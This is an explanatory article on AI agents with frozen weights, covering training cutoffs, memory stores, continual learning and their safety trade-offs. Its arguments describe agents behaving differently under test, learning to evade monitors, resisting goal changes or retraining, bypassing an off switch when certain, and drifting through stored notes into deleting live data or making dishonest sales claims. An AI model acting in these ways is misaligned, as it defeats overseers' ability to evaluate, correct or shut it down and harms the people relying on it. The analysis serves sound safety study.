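# Frozen-weight AI agents: the safety consequences of systems that cannot durably update their beliefs

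## What is fixed in a deployed model and what can still change

A frozen-weight agent is an AI agent whose weights do not change while people use it. An agent here is a large language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, searching the web, editing files, and sending messages. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in the larger models, that developers set during training and that determine how the model turns input into output. Most commercial agents have frozen weights, so they do not retain what they learn from a user from one day to the next unless other software stores it.

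Frozen weights matter for safety because an agent that cannot learn during use cannot pick up bad habits in its weights, but it also cannot learn that the world has changed. How far either claim holds depends on which parts of the system are actually fixed.

### Training, cutoff and release

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token in a text. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. Training adjusts the model's weights in a very large number of small steps until those probabilities come close to the patterns in the training data. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes two stages of training for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Pretraining on large and varied datasets gives the model its command of language, and post-training then aims to align its behaviour with the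 values in a document called Claude's constitution. The training data may include some user data, obtained through bug reports or with the user's permission. This data can affect a later model, but it does not change the weights of the model the user was talking to.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A model is released after its cutoff and stays in use for much longer. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of June 9, 2026, and a commitment not to retire the model before June 9, 2027. The model was more than four months behind on the day of its release and will be more than sixteen months behind on the earliest day it can be retired. Its successor had a shorter gap, with a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on September 1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A new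 version does not always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for the next version, Fable 5.2.

A model's knowledge is also less reliable for the last months before its training cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was most reliable only through January 2025. People keep writing about an event for years, so any dataset covers its own last months thinly. A stale belief is one that was true or likely in the training data but is no longer true. Because the weights contain no clock, a model can also be wrong about the current date, and experiments have measured this error.

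### Why the weights stay fixed

A model usually goes through four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates them with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to some date and freeze the weights. Evaluators test it for safety and ability, and users then work with it for months, during which it does not learn. To improve it, the developers collect feedback, train a second version, test that version and release it.

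The reasons for this separation are partly technical and partly economic. When a neural network trains on new material, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the problem as notoriously hard and reports some evidence that larger language models may suffer from it more. A company also saves money by processing many users' requests together through one shared copy of the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that the company would lose those savings if each user's conversations altered the weights. Keeping the weights fixed also means that the deployed model has the same weights that evaluators tested.

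Some companies promise in writing not to change a model after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and that an updated version gets a new identifier. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts a shorter alias that points to the most recent dated version, so the weights behind an alias could change.

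### Where change is still possible

The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The current Claude models have a context window of one million tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, so a million tokens would be more than 2,000 pages. Text in the window can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The effect can be large; a handful of examples can teach a model an unfamiliar notation or a team's way of laying out code. The change is lost when the session ends, because the text is no longer in the window.

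Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and placing them in the context window. A program turns the user's question into a search, runs it over a collection of files or the open web, and inserts the best matches next to the question for the model to use in its answer. Retrieval is the standard remedy for stale beliefs, but it leaves the old fact in the weights, so the model can give the old answer again whenever the search fails to find the new information or nobody runs a search.

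A memory store is a set of files or a database that an agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds of file. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions. The agent writes its own notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections it has received, deadlines and decisions, and where to find outside information. At the start of each session, the software loads the instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the notes, whichever is less. The detailed notes stay on disk until the agent opens them. The manual warns that the model receives all of this as context and is not guaranteed to follow it. If two instructions conflict, the agent may follow either.

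An agent can also store a correct note and never use it. For this reason, the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes accurate storage from learning. By its criteria, an agent has learned only if the gain survives delay and interference, remains open to revision when the world changes, and carries over to tasks beyond the recorded episode.

Long tasks fill even a large context window. Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. In the version Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model itself summarizes the older turns. This is meant to keep the conversation within the limit and to maintain quality, which falls as a conversation grows. In Claude Code, the project's main instruction file is reloaded from disk after compaction, but instructions the user gave only in conversation may be lost. Anthropic's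 *Context editing* describes a blunter method, in which software clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model.

The program around the model can also change. It sets the agent's tools, its permissions and the instructions at the top of its context. Connecting an agent to a company's payment system, for example, changes what it can do without changing its weights. Users don't always control this program. Anthropic notes that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model stays fixed, and that this sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. The program can also enforce firm limits. A Claude Code "hook", for instance, is a command that runs at a set point, such as before every commit, whether or not the model calls it.

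Developers can also change the weights themselves by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, and researchers are working on systems that adjust some of their weights during use. Unlike a saved note, a change to the weights is by default neither bounded nor legible. A bounded update cannot carry the agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and a legible update is in a form that people or monitors can read, such as plain text. If retrieval turns up a harmful document, somebody can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay points out.

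Stored text is usually easier to read and its effects are easier to limit, but not always. OpenAI's compaction, for example, returns an encrypted item that a developer can pass back to the model but cannot read. A short plain-text note is readable, but its effects may not be limited in any useful sense, since one sentence can redirect much of what an agent does.

### Four levels of change

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts these possibilities by where the change happens. "CL" stands for continual learning.

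| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to keep | A model that answers each query independently |
| CL1, in-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | A chat with several turns |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, an agent's notes files |
| CL3, parameter-based | Weights or other system parameters | Across sessions | Weight updates during deployment |

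In the scheme's mathematical form, z is the system's internal state, which includes earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights, and anything else that affects the next answer. Given an input x, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution p(y | z, x). Each exchange can update z. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value z₀, so the distribution of answers depends only on x, for every user and on every day. At the other levels, z can change, so the same question can have a different distribution of answers next week.

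An agent can learn at more than one level. For example, an agent with a notes file normally learns within its sessions as well. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning by a user and the release of new versions, since neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. Some of their boundaries between levels are imprecise. They put retrieval at CL2, for instance, though an agent that searches a library it cannot write to stores none of its own experience. They put changes to an agent's architecture at CL3, along with changes to its weights, because they count the way models connect within a system among its parameters.

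In this scheme, "frozen" describes a system that cannot adapt at all. A frozen-weight agent can be at any of the first three levels, and one with memory is at CL2. Its behaviour can still change because the same weights produce different actions in different contexts. The paper uses "continual learning" for all three CL levels. For questions of safety, it is more useful to define the term more narrowly, as lasting change in an agent during deployment, through stored memory or through its weights. This includes CL2 and CL3 but excludes changes that vanish with the session, although the distinction is less clear when a session runs for weeks on repeated compaction. Most of the practical effort has gone into text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing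 context.

### Beliefs and values

Whether a change in an agent matters depends on what changed. A belief is what a model's answers and actions imply it takes to be true, with no claim about inner experience. A value is what a model's choices show it treats as worth doing, protecting or avoiding. Value drift is a change in an agent's values after testing that its developers did not intend. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly distinguish propensities, such as honesty and patterns of refusal, from factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record. Propensities shape behaviour across many more situations than a billing record, which matters only where billing comes up.

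In practice, an agent's beliefs are hard to separate from its preferences, because any single choice depends on both. An agent that refuses to delete a folder may believe the folder is the only copy, or it may prefer to avoid deletion even when a copy exists. A tester can distinguish these by telling the agent that a backup exists and watching whether it still refuses, but the result only explains that one case.

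Pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights, and Barez's essay stresses that no firewall separates the weights that carry safety from those that carry ability. In one of his CodeBot scenarios, for example, users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose. A model that learned from these exchanges would come to treat an objection as a sign of good faith and would refuse less often. That change could be described as a more accurate belief about users or as a weaker commitment to refusing, but the update to the weights would be the same either way.

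### One agent, three sessions

A hypothetical coding agent maintains a small company's web shop. At its training cutoff, the standard payment library was at version 4. Version 5, which uses different commands, came out two months later.

On Monday a developer asks an agent for a refund function, and the agent writes it for version 4. The developer explains that the shop has moved to version 5, so the agent rewrites the function and uses version 5 for the rest of the session. Later, while tidying up, it asks before deleting a temporary folder. The correction added a few lines of text to the context window, which is a change at CL1, but did not change the weights.

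On Tuesday the agent starts with an empty context window and writes for version 4 again. The developer repeats the correction, gives the agent a notes file and tells it to record what it will need. It writes that payments use version 5. That afternoon, while they are rebuilding the test system, the developer mentions that the orders table holds only dummy data this week and can be deleted. The agent writes, "Orders table holds dummy data, safe to wipe." The note omits "this week" and the fact that the remark was about the test system. Both notes are now in the memory store, which is a change at CL2.

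Three weeks later, the software loads the file into a new session. The agent uses version 5 on its first attempt. When an update to the orders table fails, the agent consults its notes and wipes the table, which is now live and holds real orders. Within the same hour, it asks before deleting a log file that the notes don't mention.

Judging by the log file, the agent still treats other people's data as worth protecting, and it acted on a false belief that it had written down itself, though it would look reckless to somebody who saw only the wipe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) proposes clearing the context, removing records or restoring earlier weights to find out where an improvement persists, and the same procedure can locate a fault. This fault persists in a fresh session, so it is not in the context window alone. If the developer deletes the note about the orders table, the agent goes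 back to asking. Deleting the whole file also brings back the agent's belief about version 4, which was in the weights all along.

A date on the note might have prevented the loss, because an agent that saw the note was three weeks old would have had some reason to check the table before wiping it. Claude Code stamps its memory files with the time of writing to show how current a fact is. If the developer had instead complained on Tuesday about being asked too many questions, the agent might have written "Do not ask before deleting" and wiped the table for that reason. The stored text would then have changed what the agent protects, without any change to its weights.

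The first question about frozen-weight agents is whether fixed weights keep their values stable when so much of what an agent does depends on text that changes. The second is how outdated fixed weights leave their beliefs, and how much of this retrieval and memory can correct.

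## Arguments for and against keeping weights fixed

The main argument for fixed weights is that evaluators' findings still describe the model after testing, because it hasn't changed. The main argument against them is that a model that cannot learn repeats its mistakes and cannot discover that people want something other than what its developers assumed. Part of this debate predates language models and concerns idealised agents with explicit goals, so its results need some adapting before they apply to a network with fixed weights.

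### What freezing protects

An evaluator's report is informative only because the released model is the same as the one tested, as the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. In one of its examples, experts test whether a model gives meaningful help with biological weapons by making increasingly sophisticated requests and measuring how much dangerous information the model provides. The result holds until the next version if the weights are frozen, but it would gradually become outdated if they changed with every conversation.

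This could happen without an attacker. The essay's CodeBot, for example, might learn about software exploits from security researchers' legitimate discussions and become more capable of attacks than it was when evaluators tested it. It might also become more cautious in exchanges that look like tests than in ordinary use. Frequent retesting might not solve this, because the model would also learn from the tests.

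*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes a "last-mover advantage" that safety work now has. In post-training, developers can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add examples of the conduct they want, and no later training overwrites the result. An agent that learned on the job would in effect be trained again, this time to do the job well, on data that nobody had selected for safety. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. The comparison makes the worry plausible but is weak evidence about neural networks.

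Safety training could also fail without being overwritten. A model learns to refuse harmful requests using the concepts it has at the time, such as what counts as deception or who counts as a person. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the possibility that later learning would shift these concepts, so that the model no longer refuses requests it used to refuse reliably.

Some other safeguards also depend on developers making the last change to the model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A frozen model may still encounter that material in its context window, but it can absorb and combine only so much there, while an agent with lasting learning could build up the missing knowledge over months. An attacker could supply it one innocuous item at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning. Lasting learning could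 also weaken monitoring. If a model learns from the scores that a less capable, trusted model gives its work, it is being trained to get past the monitor.

Freezing the weights also prevents one user's conversations from changing the model for everyone else. If somebody pastes a password into a chat or repeats a falsehood a thousand times, the weights that produce other people's answers stay the same. This protection is incomplete, because a shared memory store can carry text from one user to another, and developers may train a later model on user data.

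These arguments are strong for the weights but weaker for the whole agent, because the evaluators tested the weights with particular instructions and usually without months of accumulated notes. Freezing the weights also preserves any flaw the tests missed.

### Would an agent protect its own goals?

A different, older argument for stable values comes from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational agent in this sense picks the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning at chess. If someone tries to change the function so that the robot also plays checkers, the robot resists because a future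 with checkers would contain less chess, and its current function would rate that future lower.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. The agent needs no attachment to its goals beyond wanting to achieve them. The argument applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent would routinely revise its subgoals as it learned more. Bostrom also lists exceptions in which an agent might change its final goals. For example, it might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a complicated goal that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*,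 likewise argue that a general AI might change its goals to cooperate and bargain better.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out when the argument holds. At each step, their agent acts on the world and also chooses its policy or utility function for the next step. They prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that evaluates each future with the utility function it will have then has a reason to install one that is easy to satisfy. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command that permanently sets its utility to the maximum. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its goals.

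Some philosophers reject the instrumental argument altogether. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it has, because it takes the necessary steps while it has the goal and afterwards no longer has it. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she gives up a necessary means to a goal she still holds. The reply seems right for a goal about the state of the wall, but it would fail for an agent that cared only about satisfying whatever goals it had at the time. Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction.

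None of this explains why a frozen-weight agent's values stay the same. As one of the paper's authors points out in that discussion, an AI that keeps a goal because it is unable to change it isn't keeping it for instrumental reasons. Frozen weights preserve good and bad values equally well, and the stability of a model's values is no evidence that it would choose to keep them.

The theory of goal-content integrity becomes relevant when an agent can influence the process that sets its weights or its successor's. A coding agent cannot change its own weights during a session, but it might have access to training code, or behave differently when it expects developers to use its answers for retraining. If an agent did have the kind of goals Omohundro describes, it would have a reason to interfere with retraining, which would count against relying on retraining to correct its values later.

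### Repeated errors and the speed of correction

A frozen model can repeat a mistake even after a user has corrected it a hundred times. Every copy has the same weights, so the mistake also recurs for other users. Suppose a fault appears in one session out of 10,000 and agents run a million sessions a day. That is 100 failures a day, or 9,000 if the next release is 90 days away. Developers can add a warning to the agent's instructions in the meantime. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that quick retraining could be a more robust repair, but leaves open whether methods that teach an agent new skills would work as well for alignment. An update shared by every copy would also spread errors as quickly as corrections.

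In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more formal argument that relies on retraining. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a long period. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers collect the new cases and train it on them, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

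The formal version uses three quantities. T is the total number of decisions, ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can change expected utility, and k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of new data. The aim is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most on the order of

ρ × k × √T.

Christiano derives this by splitting the total loss into the losses from individual decisions and applying a result from online learning, the theory of systems that train on data as it arrives. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The result is proved only for convex losses, roughly those with a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that they would behave similarly.

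This argument still applies if a developer freezes a model during use, collects data, retrains it and releases a new version. The delay between updates matters because the bound is proportional to k. At a constant rate of use, retraining every four months gives a bound about 17 times as large as retraining every week.

The low-stakes condition is harder to meet. An agent that can delete a company's only copy of its orders can do serious damage with one command, and retraining the agent later won't restore the data. Christiano also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. He warns that even if every decision is small, things could get worse over thousands of steps that nobody understands.

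### Agents that are unsure what people want

Another objection to fixed models comes from work on assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the framework. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. Its objective, to maximize the human's reward, never changes. For example, it might learn that a person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

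Their office-supplies example shows why it matters how the human teaches. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each to show that the preference is weak, the human gives up 0.04 and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Both benefit when the human chooses what to make as a lesson and the robot interprets it as one.

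Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

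Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability to the action being worth 1 and a 10% probability to it being worth −5. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.4. If the human always judges correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the human blocks the bad case. Δ is 0.5, so the robot should leave the switch alone.

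If the robot is certain that the action is worth 1, and the human wrongly stops it one time in 20, then waiting is worth 0.95 and acting is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain about U has a reason to bypass the human unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human communicates a preference and the robot estimates utilities from it. In this model, if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

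In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Deferring can also be wrong. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The model covers a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U, the action's value to the human, from another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

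A robot's uncertainty about its reward function gives it a reason to defer to humans only if it treats their behaviour as evidence, and this condition is important for frozen-weight agents. An agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward function can replace its distribution over possible reward functions with the average and act exactly as if it were certain. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning includes a version of its game in which the robot learns from the human in one phase and then acts alone in a deployment phase, where it receives no further evidence and maximizes reward under its average estimate. A model that learned about people in training and ignored everything they did afterwards would be in the same position and would have lost this reason to defer.

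### Values that go out of date

People's preferences and their judgement of what is right can change, but assistance games usually assume that θ, which represents those preferences, is static. A model trained on the psychiatric literature of 1970 would have learned to treat homosexuality as a mental disorder, a classification that the American Psychiatric Association dropped in 1973. Its developers could have tested it thoroughly in 1970 and found that it agreed with the experts. If it had stayed in use, freezing its weights would have preserved the mistake.

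Part of this problem is a stale belief. If the model is trying to follow current medical guidance, putting a new manual in its context window may be enough to correct it. But if training has taught it to disapprove of certain people, it may read the new manual and still treat them worse. Bostrom makes a similar distinction for humans, who want their beliefs about their own values to change as they learn about themselves, and sometimes willingly change the values too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls some refinement of an AI's goals "desirable and necessary", but adds that such changes are unpredictable and can go badly.

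Frozen weights alone do not lock in a period's values, because developers can replace the model, and a release cycle of several months is short compared with most moral change. Lock-in becomes a more serious risk if each model passes its values to the next, through training data it wrote or answers it graded, or if institutions come to depend on one model and stop replacing it. An agent that resisted changes to its goals would make the problem worse. But an agent that could revise its own values might not follow the improvements people make, and it could lose values that were right. The history of moral error is therefore a good argument for regular, deliberate revision, but a much weaker one for letting each deployed agent revise itself.

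### Learning with the same weights

Several of these objections assume that an agent with fixed weights cannot learn, but such an agent can still change its behavior in response to new observations. In an assistance game, the robot's policy is a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns the next action, so the robot can act differently as the history grows even if the function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues similarly treat a standard learning algorithm as a single policy, even though its response to a given situation changes with experience. By this definition, a language model that responds to a correction in its context window has not modified itself.

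*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives an example of such a correction. Its assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, including houses it never saw in training. In one case it builds the walls a block too high. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant infers the right height and removes the others. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) develops strategies that a robot can compute while it is running, and solves the assistance game exactly for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Longer interactions are harder. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for assistants that meet the same person repeatedly and see only that person's actions.

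These results show that fixed weights are compatible with deference, but not that language models maintain a calibrated distribution over what their users want. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that in-context learning may be limited to combining concepts the model already has. If so, a new kind of preference could be hard to teach in context.

At the end of a session, the agent also loses what it has learned about the user. This is inefficient, but it has a safety advantage because it restores the agent's original uncertainty about what the user wants. In the off-switch game, the robot has less incentive to wait for human approval as it becomes more certain of what the human wants. An agent that keeps learning about a person could therefore become harder to correct, especially if it has learned something false.

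A memory store avoids the reset without changing the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests this approach with feedback from deployment and reports mixed results. With a memory store, Mistral Large went from no successes in four attempts to three on one task, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from one success to none on another.

Developers could also keep a learning agent inside the company and release frozen snapshots of it, each after a full evaluation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this plausible for agents with unbounded updates, but only if open-source competitors do not push companies to release the learning agents themselves and regulators do not press for a smaller gap between internal and public systems. Outside users would still get a fixed, tested model, though the company's own staff would be working with the version that keeps changing. More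 frequent snapshots would reduce the latency in Christiano's argument.

### A worked example: reading the clock

Fixed weights can also encode the expectation that time has passed since training. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an agent has to decide whether a computer system is real or a staged copy built for a test, a question that agents have got wrong in practice. The agent puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the system is real, then checks the clock, which reads 2026.

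One model assumes the year is 2025. It gives a date of 2026 a probability of 1% on a real system, where only a fault would produce it, and 20% on a staged one, where the testers may have set any date. Another model has the same training cutoff but expects people to use it well after that, so it gives the 2026 date a probability of 60% on a real system. By Bayes' rule, each model multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities.

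| What the model assumes | P(clock reads 2026, if real) | P(clock reads 2026, if staged) | Odds that the system is real | P(real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2025 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.2 | about 0.17 |
| It is in use after its cutoff | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 12 | about 0.92 |

The same clock reading makes one model fairly confident that the system is staged and the other more confident that it is real. To get this right, each model needs a sensible expectation about the date, which training could provide without any learning during use.

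Whether the agent should act also depends on the stakes. Suppose a risky command has a value of 1 if the system is staged and −100 if it is real. If p is the probability that the system is real, the expected value of acting is (1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 1/101, or about 1%. The model with the stale belief puts p at 17%, so its expected value of acting is about −16, compared with about −92 for the other model. The stale belief makes the command look much less dangerous than it is, but still not worth running. If the first model runs it anyway, something else has gone wrong too, such as how the model weighs harm to other people.

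The stale belief would determine whether the agent acts if the command were less harmful. At a probability of 17%, acting is worthwhile whenever the harm is less than five times the gain. For the better-informed model, the harm would have to be less than a twelfth of the gain. Between those limits, the agent would act only because it is mistaken about the date.

Further clues can make the error worse. Suppose the agent also finds a file dated 2026 and a software version it has never heard of. If it treats each as independent evidence with the same 1-to-20 ratio as the clock, the file lowers the odds that the system is real to 1 to 100, exactly where the risky command breaks even, and the software version lowers them much further. But all three clues have the same explanation, that the agent is wrong about the year. If the agent gives that explanation a 1% chance from the start, and a staged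 system is as likely to show all three clues as to show the clock, the probability that the system is real stays at about 17% however many such clues the agent finds.

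## Arguments that lasting memory would change an agent's values

In the web-shop example, a false note in an agent's memory store led it to wipe live data. Several writers argue that stored beliefs could also change what an agent protects or pursues, even if the agent reasoned sensibly to each one.

### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to work in psychology and neuroscience, made this argument in April 2025 in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

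Herd's first premise is that developers will give useful agents a lasting memory. He compares a model without one to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, in which brain damage prevents new memories but leaves old knowledge intact. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but a supervisor would have to foresee every unusual case. An ordinary clerk has to be told only once that people often swap two fields on a form. Memory also saves computation, since the agent doesn't have to solve the same problem twice. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Coding agents now write their own notes, so this premise needs little further defence.

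The second premise is that an agent with memory accumulates beliefs that affect its behavior. A conclusion is worth storing only if it would change what the agent does later. Herd's examples range from a belief about which folder certain reports belong in to the belief that AI agents are a type of person.

The third premise is that beliefs determine what a goal means in practice. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent committed to being helpful, harmless and honest to people would apply that commitment very differently if it concluded that "people" includes some animals or AIs.

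Suppose an agent runs a company's computing jobs overnight, with the standing instruction "Keep costs down and do no harm to anyone." It hands work to helper agents and shuts them down when they are idle. One night, after a long job on theories of mind, it writes in its notes that AI agents can be harmed and count as "anyone". From then on it leaves idle helpers running, and the bill rises. Nobody has edited the instruction, and the agent would still quote it correctly. But it now protects its helpers, so in the sense used here its values have changed. Its weights are the same, and it would probably resume the shutdowns if somebody deleted the note.

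A note that idle helpers hold customers' unsaved work would also stop the shutdowns, and the company would welcome that. This is why Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent learning that shifts an agent's values without also preventing useful learning. A reviewer could treat the two notes differently, because someone can check whether a helper holds unsaved work, but nobody can tell from a log file whether it counts as "anyone". But the vegetarian child learned a plain fact, so a filter that allowed all factual notes would miss some changes in values.

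The argument shows that memory can change an agent's values, but not that the change would be large or bad. Herd accepts that most learning only helps an agent pursue the same goals more effectively. Memory matters mainly because it makes rare conclusions last. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching some unusual conclusion in each session and forgets it afterward, only the session in which it reaches the conclusion is affected. If it saves the conclusion, nobody removes it and every later session acts on it, there is a 63% chance that the agent will be acting on it after 10,000 sessions.

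### Learning from work that nobody selected for safety

Herd also co-wrote *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. One of the essays, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The agent could learn from work that nobody selected for safety, reflect on its goals and keep its conclusions, or take on values from other running copies of the model.

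On the first route, an agent would learn whatever earns success at its job, just as some people who bill by the hour become less honest about their time. The essay's closest example from AI research is a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Tasks that last for weeks might also encourage an agent to care more about outcomes and less about how it reaches them.

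With frozen weights, a similar process could happen through an agent's notes. A sales agent that records what works might write, "Customers decide faster when I mention that stock is low." The note may be accurate, and stock may have been low that day, but in a later session the agent could make the same claim when the warehouse is full. The damage would depend on how the model responds to the note, and a model with strong honesty training might check the stock first. If the agent learned through its weights, the same experience could affect its honesty in unrelated settings, as some fine-tuning experiments suggest.

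The usual reply is better character training, post-training meant to give a model stable traits such as honesty. The essay is cautiously optimistic that such training will make the assistant's character hard to override, even under heavy fine-tuning. For agents whose weights change during use, it suggests doing a little character training every day before the agent goes back to work. A frozen-weight agent doesn't need this daily training, but its character would still have to withstand the influence of months of notes about what gets results.

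### Value systematization

The second route relies on value systematization, an idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Value systematization* defines it as a process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and preserving existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarians accept conclusions that most people reject because they give simplicity more weight.

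Ngo expects early AGIs to have a mixture of values, some of them undesirable but rarely decisive. An AI might care about obedience and honesty, for example, but also about appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people. The last two could merge into a general aim of gaining influence over humans, which would affect many more decisions than either did alone. Similarly, curiosity and a liking for new tools could become a desire for power. Values could also merge into a good aim, such as when obedience and human morality combine into doing what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions.

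Ngo also describes forces in the other direction. Values can become narrower. For example, an AI that valued resources in general, and then trained only in settings where the resource was money, might end up valuing only money. Humans systematize their morals but seldom their taste in food, and Ngo suspects that AIs will systematize less than humans do, since neural networks have more capacity and less need to simplify.

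Much of Ngo's case concerns training, which favours simple solutions, but that pressure ends when developers freeze the weights. A frozen-weight agent could systematize its values only by reasoning about them in text and saving the result. A small memory might create some new pressure to simplify, because one general rule takes less space than many specific notes. But an agent that replaced 40 notes about when to consult particular people with "Ask only when a mistake would be serious" would lose the exceptions in those notes.

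*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists four things that could prompt an agent to reflect on its goals:

- Its goals conflict. An honest answer might help somebody do harm, for example, so the agent has to rank honesty against harmlessness.
- Its developers want it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution expresses the hope that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, in which it endorses its core values after careful thought.
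- It meets a situation unlike its training, where people have no clear preferences, and has to work out what they would endorse.
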